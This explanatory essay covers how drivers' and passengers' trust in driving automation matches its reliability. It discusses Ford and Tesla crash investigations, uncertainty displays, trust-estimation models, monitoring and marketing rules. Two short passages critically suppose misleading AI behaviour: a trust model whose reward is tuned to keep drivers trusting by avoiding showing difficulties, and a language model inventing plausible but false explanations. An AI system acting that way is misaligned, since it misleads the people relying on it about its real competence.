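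Ford had seen signs years earlier that drivers misunderstood these systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, published in February 2026, describes confidential Ford studies. In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise. One in four wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back into its lane if the steering failed and the car left the lane. In a 2019 test of Ford's own system, 60% believed this, and 10% didn't respond to the first prompts to take over.

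Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it then improved the displays and alerts, and that nearly everyone in prelaunch tests understood the critical features after one drive. It also said it had found no sign of confusion among customers since. General Motors objected that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving. Both companies have a commercial interest in these answers, but the studies did test early versions on people new to them.

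Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that, after the NTSB hearing, Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and said it would take the recommendations seriously. This is compatible with NTSB's view that a stationary car at night and at motorway speed was probably more than the Ford's collision-avoidance systems could handle. The systems could therefore miss the car without being broken. The driver's mistake was to expect them to handle it, or not to think about whether they could.

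The NTSB has asked Ford to change BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve driver attention, but it can't order a recall. NHTSA can, and its separate investigation was still open in February 2026. By then NHTSA had received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other driving aids. Ford said that about three dozen of these reports involved crashes, nine of them with the hands-free feature on.

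Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford has since announced that customers have driven one billion hands-free miles. The total shows how rarely an individual owner will see a serious failure, but not whether the same drivers are safer with BlueCruise than without it. The NTSB also warns that the crash data on such systems are probably incomplete, because manufacturers don't learn of every crash.

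### The Tesla investigations

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas drove into parked emergency vehicles. When it closed the case in April 2024, it had identified 467 relevant crashes, 13 of them fatal. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle. In 145, the Tesla left the road on a slippery surface, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

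NHTSA concluded that Autopilot let drivers do too much with too little supervision, which led to foreseeable misuse. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars for a software update that strengthened attention warnings. The following April, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough.

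The investigation of Full Self-Driving covers about 3.2 million cars and examines whether the software detects when glare, fog or dust has made its cameras unreliable. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA has studied nine crashes in which the system failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. In several of these crashes, the system had lost track of the car ahead or never detected it.

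Tesla said that a later software update would have affected about a third of those crashes. NHTSA isn't convinced and notes that failures occurred before and after updates. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives initial figures of 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Tesla did not comment at the time but released a software update that week.

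A driver's account is weak evidence of what the system was doing. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. In October 2026 another Tesla drove onto a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on. That would be extreme reliance on a system that requires supervision, but when Digital Trends reported the crash, investigators had not confirmed that the software was active.

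### Overtrust and other causes

News reports often describe all of these crashes as overtrust, but several different problems can have the same result.

A distracted driver may know that the car can miss a stopped vehicle and still look at her phone, as many people do in cars with no automation. To find out whether automation is responsible, researchers have to compare the same drivers with and without it, or early and late in their use of it, as IIHS did with the Volvo drivers. Distraction and overtrust can also reinforce each other, since every message a driver reads without crashing makes the next one seem safer.

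Some drivers are wrong about which system is on, or whether any is. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness*, an overview of driver monitoring, describes this mode confusion as a common problem with Level 2 systems. In 2026, Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, bent down to pick up his phone because he wrongly assumed that the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. A more reliable system would not have helped, because the system was off. He said that he used to have "zero worries" with it on at low speed, so overtrust probably contributed to the crash, though the immediate mistake was about the mode. The 111 Teslas that left the road after an accidental disengagement may include similar cases. In Ford's 2019 study, more than half of the participants failed to press the correct button for the cruise control.

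In other crashes the driver has too little time to stop, however much she trusts the system. At 72 mph she needs 123 metres to react and stop, a distance the car covers in 3.8 seconds at that speed. An alert one second before impact is too late, even if she was watching the road but couldn't see the obstacle in fog. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people hold drivers responsible for crashes they can't reasonably avoid, and that supervising a system for a long time makes it harder to respond quickly. The Autopilot crashes with five or more seconds of warning are therefore much better evidence of misplaced reliance than the Full Self-Driving crashes in which the alert came just before impact.

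The driver in Philadelphia was also speeding. At the 45 mph limit, she would have needed about 59 metres to stop instead of 123. The NTSB thinks the car would also have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the impact at that speed. More accurate trust in the system might have made her watch the road, but she would still have been intoxicated.

### Useful functions that drivers switch off

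Trust can also be too low. IIHS researchers checked 983 cars brought to dealerships for servicing and found that 93% had front crash prevention switched on, but only 51% had lane-departure warning or a similar function on. Yet in police records, cars with lane-departure warning had 21% fewer injury crashes of the types it is meant to prevent, such as running off the road.

That 21% includes cars whose owners had switched the warning off. If about half had done so, and their driving was otherwise similar, the warning would have to prevent around 40% of these crashes when it is on. Many owners would be giving up a considerable benefit.

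Unneeded alarms are a likely reason drivers turn off lane-departure warnings. The system can sound an alarm when the driver deliberately crosses a line to give a cyclist room, or when it mistakes an old marking for the edge of the lane. But turning the warning off doesn't necessarily mean the driver distrusts it. In a University of Michigan field study of General Motors cars, published in 2016, drivers left the warning on more often when it vibrated the seat than when it beeped. This suggests that many people dislike the noise or being embarrassed in front of passengers.

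Experience of failures can also lower trust too far. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, students who had watched ten failures took about four more videos to adjust their ratings, while those who had watched ten successes took about two. This may affect emergency braking most. A driver remembers the one time it braked for a shadow, but she may go years without needing it. The Ford in the NTSB investigation let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking, so one false alarm could lead a driver to give up its protection on every later trip.

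## Helping drivers and passengers match their trust to the system

Drivers' trust matches a system's reliability only if it falls when the system gets worse, for example in fog, and recovers when the fog clears. If a manufacturer made drivers trust their cars less in general, some would watch the road more closely, but others would switch off the emergency braking. To test whether trust follows reliability, researchers have to compare people's trust or behaviour across conditions where the system's reliability differs, but many experiments record only whether average trust went up.

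### Showing the driver when the system is unsure

An uncertainty display shows the driver how able the car currently is to drive itself. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested one with 59 Swedish drivers, who supervised a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group had a display of seven bars on the instrument panel, and the other had no display. Drivers with the bars took control faster when they needed to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which Helldin and colleagues took as a sign of better calibration. The faster takeovers support that interpretation, but lower trust alone would not, because the bars might simply have worried people.

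In the same year, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath tested a simpler display, a schematic face that looked uncertain in unclear situations. Drivers who saw it had a larger safety margin when the automation failed, and they also trusted the automation more. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts this result with that of Helldin and colleagues. Both displays may have helped, so a change in average trust is a poor way to judge them.

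Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues ran a better test in *Automation Transparency*. Thirty-four people rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 70 mph while searching for targets on a tablet. The fog varied between four levels. Only one group had a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel. It beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in thick fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate went up. Several times during the drive, everyone rated as a percentage how far they trusted the car to drive safely.

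Trust varied with the fog only in the group with the heartbeat. That group also did less of the tablet task and looked at the road more in thick fog. The other group could see the same fog through the windscreen but hardly changed its behaviour. At the end of the drive, the car was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle when it asked the driver to take over.

| | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
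| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. The display increased the shortest time to collision by 0.77 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But with so few people and one takeover each, the true effect could be from very small to about twice that size. The difference in the last row could be due to chance.

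The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort, solved fewer tablet tasks even in clear air, and spent 12% of the time before the takeover looking at the display. Some disliked having to check it constantly. Kunze and colleagues suggest a display that people can notice without looking straight at it. They also warn that drivers may stop checking the display if the car keeps driving safely.

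Longer studies have mostly measured how much people trust the system rather than how well their trust matches its performance. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (2025), Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed driving videos to 50 people twice a day for three days. Software coloured the vehicles blue and the pedestrians red, and placed icons over pedestrians' heads to show whether they were likely to cross. The colours and icons came from real neural networks and included their mistakes. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third.

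The study shows that trust rose, but not that it became more accurate. The networks were no better on the third day than on the first. Everyone saw the colours and icons, so trust may also have risen because people had watched several rides without a crash. Studies in real vehicles have the same limitation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reports that, in those studies, showing what the car had detected and where it planned to go made the ride more pleasant and the display more useful, but a display can do both without helping anyone notice when the car is about to fail.

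### When the displayed confidence is wrong

The heartbeat in Kunze and colleagues' simulator was always accurate because the researchers tied it to the density of the fog. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and its confidence scores may be poorly calibrated.

Suppose a driver's trust before looking at the display is *T₀*, the display shows a confidence of *s*, and she gives the display a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Her new trust is (1 − w) × T₀ + w × s, and her trust gap becomes

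G = (1 − w) × (T₀ − R) + w × (s − R)

where *R* is the detector's reliability. On an unlit road, R might be 0.70 and T₀ 0.90, a gap of 0.20. If the display shows 0.72 and she gives it half the weight, the gap falls to 0.11. If it shows 0.95, the gap rises to 0.225. When both are too high, the display helps only if its error is smaller than hers, and the more she believes an overconfident display, the more it misleads her.

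People are bad at noticing such errors. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to work out which city a photograph showed. Each person chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then chose again. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in all three groups, but the average confidence shown differed between groups.

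| Average confidence shown | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Accurate confidence percentages helped people most. Only 26% of those shown inflated percentages recognised that the figures were too high, and most thought they were about right. This group's rate of misuse (following wrong suggestions) was 41%, compared with 28% in the group shown accurate percentages.

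A second experiment, with another 126 people, tried to fix this. The researchers told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after every practice photograph. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions. But they also trusted the suggestions less, although these were still right 70% of the time, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their final results did not improve significantly. If a manufacturer admits that its display is overconfident, drivers may likewise ignore it, even when it correctly warns of fog. Identifying a city is much less urgent than braking, so the percentages for drivers could be quite different.

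Even a perfectly calibrated display shows no number for a pedestrian the detector has missed. To address this, designers can base the display on conditions the car measures separately, such as fog density, and on test results from those conditions. The driver then sees "poor visibility" even when the detector reports an empty road with high confidence. This works only for conditions that someone has measured and tested.

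### Telling drivers the limits beforehand

Instruction happens before the drive, so it doesn't take the driver's attention off the road. Drivers who have read or heard that the car may not brake for stationary vehicles, or have practised taking over in a simulator, should then watch more closely when the car ahead changes lanes, since it may reveal a stationary vehicle. Simulator practice also lets drivers experience a failure, which they seldom do in ordinary driving.

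In a 2017 study by Payre and colleagues, trained drivers reacted faster than untrained drivers in emergencies that required a takeover, and their trust was better calibrated (cited in Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*). DeGuzman's training experiment, described earlier, also had good results for failures that drivers could learn to predict.

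Practising a response to a system's limit is probably much more useful than being told about the limit, since explicit instructions did not prevent the crashes on Victor and colleagues' test track. A driver may remember that the car sometimes misses stationary vehicles and still expect it to brake for the one ahead, because it has braked every time recently and she has only a second or two to decide.

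The largest of these experiments on instruction involved skin lesions rather than driving. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues had 418 people in Britain judge an AI system's assessments of 15 lesions. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's answer. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident assessments, or no examples. Only the warning about small changes reliably affected how closely people's trust in each assessment matched the system's performance. People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The set of cases they saw explained far more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand, so even the useful warning had a modest effect.

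Instruction can also keep trust high when it should fall. *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) reports a driving-simulator study in which trust usually dropped for a while after a malfunction, but not among drivers who had received more information about the system in advance. Trust ratings alone cannot show whether the information had led these drivers to expect that malfunction, in which case their steady trust was reasonable, or had only reassured them, in which case they missed a useful warning.

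A driver's knowledge of the system also goes out of date. A software update can remove the weakness she practised for and introduce another, which she would have to learn about before it mattered. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced a weakness in how its vehicles handled school buses.

### Explanations, right and wrong

A displayed or spoken explanation gives the reason for a manoeuvre, such as "braking for a pedestrian". The driver or passenger can compare it with what they see outside. Ideally, they learn what the car detects and misses, and become better at predicting when it will need help.

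There is little evidence that explanations help people match their trust to the system. Among the experiments that Jansen and colleagues review, Koo and colleagues found in 2015 that giving a reason, such as "obstacle ahead", produced more trust and safer driving than only naming the manoeuvre. Ha and colleagues found in 2020 that detailed reasons produced the most trust in low-risk situations, while people preferred no explanation in high-risk ones. Omeiza and colleagues' 2021 result is more relevant to calibration, because explanations of causes made people better at predicting what the car would do without directly raising their trust. Measuring only trust would have made those explanations look ineffective.

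Explanations can also be wrong. Kaufman and three colleagues showed 232 people simulated rides in which the car explained what it was doing and why (*What Did My Car Say?*, also included in Kaufman's 2025 *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*). The driving was identical, but some explanations contained errors. After errors, people were less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to take control and less satisfied with the explanation. They also rated the car's driving ability lower. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

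Whether people were right to lower their opinion of the driving depends on where the explanation came from. For example, a car might say it is braking for a cyclist when the person is on foot. If the explanation uses the same object list as the planner, the planner also has the wrong class and may predict the wrong path, so the passenger has found a real weakness. If a separate language model wrote the explanation and introduced the error, the mistake is little evidence about the driving, but the passenger cannot tell which of the two happened.

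Trusting the car too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. A language model can produce a convincing reason for a bad manoeuvre, and an accurate explanation of ten easy stops can lead people to trust the car on dark roads, where it has not been shown to drive reliably. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence in the car without any change in its competence. She also raises the possibility that good route advice from a talking car might make people trust its driving more, though no experiment has established this. A useful trial would vary the quality of the advice and the driving separately, then record how soon people take over.

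### Estimating trust from behaviour

The methods above give everyone the same display. A driver who already watches the road closely may find it a nuisance, while one absorbed in her phone may need a stronger warning. Some researchers therefore want the car to estimate each driver's trust and choose its messages accordingly.

Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when the most important facts are hidden. Their simulated car drives through a city with many junctions, and the driver can rely on it or take over.

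| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| State | The driver's trust and workload, which the car cannot observe directly |
| Observation | Whether she relies on the automation, and where she looks |
| Action | How much information the car shows about what it has detected |
| Reward | A score that favours trust that suits the automation's reliability and counts against high workload |

Automation reliability and the complexity of the scene also influence how trust and workload change, but the display cannot alter them.

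The car keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates the belief *b* to

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

where the sum runs over every previous state *s*. The last part predicts how the driver's state has changed, and the first part corrects that prediction using what she did.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust, and then the driver looks away at a junction. If drivers with high trust do this 60% of the time and drivers with low trust 20% of the time, the probability of high trust rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. Suppose also that the detector is unreliable at this junction, so high trust carries a penalty of 10 points. Showing more information carries a penalty of 1 point for added workload but lowers the probability of high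 trust from 75% to 35%. The expected penalty is 7.5 points without the information and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 with it, so the car shows it. If the probability of high trust were only 10% and the information would lower it to 5%, the expected penalty would be 1 point without the information and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with it, so the car would not show it.

Akash and colleagues show that their model can vary the amount of information in this way. They tested the model's choices, but have not yet shown that drivers brake sooner as a result. The method also assumes that the car can identify when its detector is unreliable. If the car wrongly rates the detector as reliable, the method will treat a suitably cautious driver as undertrusting and encourage her to relax.

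The result also depends heavily on the reward. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) uses a similar model to choose a route. The model treats trust as a hidden variable, uses answers on a seven-point questionnaire as observations, and predicts whether the driver will take over when the car meets an incident. Trust tends to rise when the driver lets the car continue and it handles the incident. A company could set the reward to keep takeovers rare, and the car might then prefer routes on which the driver never sees it have difficulty. The driver would trust the car more without learning more about its limits.

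A simpler model appeared in December 2025. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, track trust *T*, perceived risk *R* and workload *W* on scales from 0 to 1. (Here R no longer stands for reliability.) Each one changes every second by a rule like this one for trust:

T(k + 1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

The input *d* is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to one driver. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if her trust is above her personal threshold, her perceived risk is below its threshold, or her workload is above its threshold. Otherwise, it predicts that she will switch the automation off.

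For a driver with a = 0.9, b = −0.03 and c = 0.08, trust settles at 0.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 on ordinary roads. In roadworks it falls towards 0.5, dropping below 0.6 after 11 seconds. If 0.6 is her threshold, she then takes over, provided she also thinks the risk is high and is not too busy.

The model needs only 12 numbers per driver, which a car could estimate from about eight minutes of driving. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to 16 people aged 19 to 31 in a simulator. It matched several of them well, and their reliance mostly followed trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one person, perhaps because nobody had a second task. But the researchers tested each model on the same drive they fitted it to, so they did not show that it can predict a driver's next trip. The drivers also had to report their trust at junctions, which few owners would tolerate.

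The larger gap for calibration is that the automation in this experiment never made a mistake. Drivers did not need to switch it off in roadworks, though they did not know that. The model can predict whether a driver will rely on the car, but it has no variable for whether that reliance is justified.

Messages also change the behaviour the car has to interpret. In Feng's example, a car nearing roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. She glances up and says, "I'm ready." She may have understood the scene, or she may just be following the prompt. A further question might settle this, but it would take time and attention she needs for the takeover.

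### Limiting reliance directly

Driver monitoring restricts what the driver can do without trying to change what she believes about the system. A camera follows her eyes or head, and some cars also sense whether her hands are on the wheel. If she looks away too long, the car shows a message, then beeps or vibrates. If she does not respond, it may slow down and switch the automation off. A lockout keeps the automation off for the rest of the trip or longer.

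How well a distraction warning works depends heavily on how it defines looking away for "too long". All new cars in the European Union have had to include such a warning since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds. At 72 mph, a car covers about 113 metres in that time, nearly the whole 123 metres that an alert driver needs to react and stop. A rule that counts only unbroken glances can also miss a driver who is distracted for most of a trip. If the limit is five seconds and any glance at the road resets the timer, a driver can repeatedly look at her phone for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second, and never get a warning despite looking away 90% of the time. Ford's BlueCruise had a weakness of this kind. A limit on the total time spent looking away in each half-minute would detect this pattern.

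In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how they monitor drivers, how they alert them and whether they lock out those who ignore the alerts. It rated one system "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". These ratings assess the design of the safeguards, so they do not show how many crashes better safeguards would prevent.

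Drivers also adapt to monitoring. The Tesla drivers IIHS studied learned to respond to warnings just in time. Counting first warnings toward a lockout would discourage this, but a driver who has lost the feature may keep using her phone while steering by hand, which could be worse.

Monitoring also cannot make a driver act. Even when the camera detects that she is looking at a stationary car, it cannot detect that she expects the brakes to come on automatically.

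### Names and advertising

Rules on marketing are meant to correct drivers' beliefs about a system before they first drive with it. The IIHS survey of system names is some evidence that such rules could help.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had broken state law, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in California for 30 days unless the company corrected the marketing. The department did not impose the suspension because, it said in February 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Since 2023, a separate California law has banned makers and dealers from naming or advertising a partially automated system in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it is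 autonomous.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring, whatever words the company uses. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve, and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

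The broader British offence matters because a company can avoid a banned word but still show a driver with her hands in her lap. Neither set of rules covers what owners post online, and both do little for someone who bought the car years ago and has had thousands of uneventful miles since. The California case depended on what buyers were likely to believe, so it provides no evidence about how much a new name changes their driving.

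### A percentage for the pedestrian

Pedestrians get no briefing and cannot see the instrument panel. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), Luo, Yu and colleagues tested whether an approaching driverless car should show pedestrians how confident it is. In the study, 26 people crossed a virtual street at night. As the car braked, it either displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%, or conveyed its confidence through uneven braking. Once it had stopped for them, it also projected a green crossing onto the road.

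People felt safer and trusted the car more with the displayed percentages than with the uneven braking. The type of signal accounted for 46% of the variation in perceived safety that the other parts of the experiment did not explain, and for 36% of the equivalent variation in trust. People also felt safer when the signal indicated high rather than low confidence. Four of the 26 participants thought the percentage showed the car's battery level.

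The study measured higher trust in the cars that displayed percentages, but it doesn't show that trust was better matched to reliability. The cars always stopped, whether the confidence was 20% or 90%, so participants had no difference in reliability to match their trust to. The cars with percentages also braked smoothly, while the others slowed down, sped up and slowed again, and people may have liked the smoother braking. No participant saw a car that braked smoothly without displaying a percentage, so the study can't separate the effect of the percentages from that of the braking.

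The percentage also showed how well the car had recognised the pedestrian and her intention to cross, when she needed to know whether it would stop. If 90% were the chance of stopping, one car in ten would keep going on average, yet one participant said 90% would make them feel safe to cross. If the car is designed to stop whenever it is unsure, 20% should not worry anyone. Seeing that the car has stopped is much better evidence than either figure, and it doesn't require the pedestrian to interpret a probability.

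### Passengers who have no controls

A robotaxi passenger cannot correct an error by steering or braking, so telling her that the detector's confidence has dropped from 95% to 80% gives her a reason to worry that she cannot act on. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues note that at full automation, such information may serve comfort and trust more than safety. A taxi company can reasonably aim to make passengers comfortable, as long as nobody treats their calm as evidence that they are better informed.

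Calibration still matters for a passenger in a driverless car because she has some choices left. Before the trip, she decides whether to take this car, a taxi or the bus, and whether to send her child in it alone. To make those choices, she needs to know how the risk of the whole trip compares with the alternatives in that day's conditions. Waymo's injury record is useful for judging an ordinary trip in Phoenix, but much less useful for the company's first winter in a snowy city. Her trust is well matched to the system if she would choose differently in those two cases, and her general rating of trust in "driverless cars" cannot show whether she would.

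During the trip, a passenger can wear her seat belt, call the company or, in many services, ask the car to pull over. If she sits quietly while it drives towards a flooded lane, she is relying on it too much. If she demands a stop on a fast road because it has braked for a shadow, she may put herself in more danger. A useful display would help her with those decisions, for example by confirming that the car has detected the water and will turn round. A trial could test this by recording when passengers ask to stop in rides with and without real hazards. Feng cites a study in which passengers negotiated with the car. Some rated it favourably while also trying to get around its refusal to speed, so even a satisfied passenger may not have understood why the car set a limit.

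### Informing people or depending on them less

Many engineers would rather spend money on a car that stays safe whatever its driver believes. They can point out that millions of people would have to receive information about the system, remember it through months of uneventful driving and act on it correctly within a second or two. Automatic braking and restrictions to suitable roads and speeds work the same way whether or not the owner has read the manual.

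A backup brake could prevent more collisions than driver training, even if drivers rely more on a car once they learn that it has a backup, which is the usual objection. As a rough calculation, suppose 28% of drivers fail to respond to an obstacle, as on Victor and colleagues' test track. An excellent training programme might halve this to 14%. Without any training, a backup brake that prevents 80% of the collisions would leave 5.6%. If drivers then became so complacent that half of them failed to respond, 10% would collide, still fewer than with training. The backup would lose its advantage only if 70% of drivers failed to respond.

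The choice therefore depends on whether the backup works when the main system fails. If the backup prevents only 20% of collisions, the collision rate is 22.4% even if nobody becomes more complacent, and training is clearly better. The BlueCruise crashes were probably closer to this case. A backup that uses the same camera as the main system may fail with it.

Those who favour better information also have a point about responsibility. A Level 2 driver is supposed to notice what the car misses, so a manufacturer that sells such a system depends on the driver's understanding of it. The manufacturer can reduce this dependence by making the feature unavailable, or lowering its top speed, where neither the car nor its backup can reliably stop. At a lower speed, an alert driver can stop in a much shorter distance, and the car's own brakes are more likely to stop it in time if the driver does nothing.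 Some owners would be annoyed to lose the feature on a fast road at night, but they would learn its limit the first time they tried to switch it on there.
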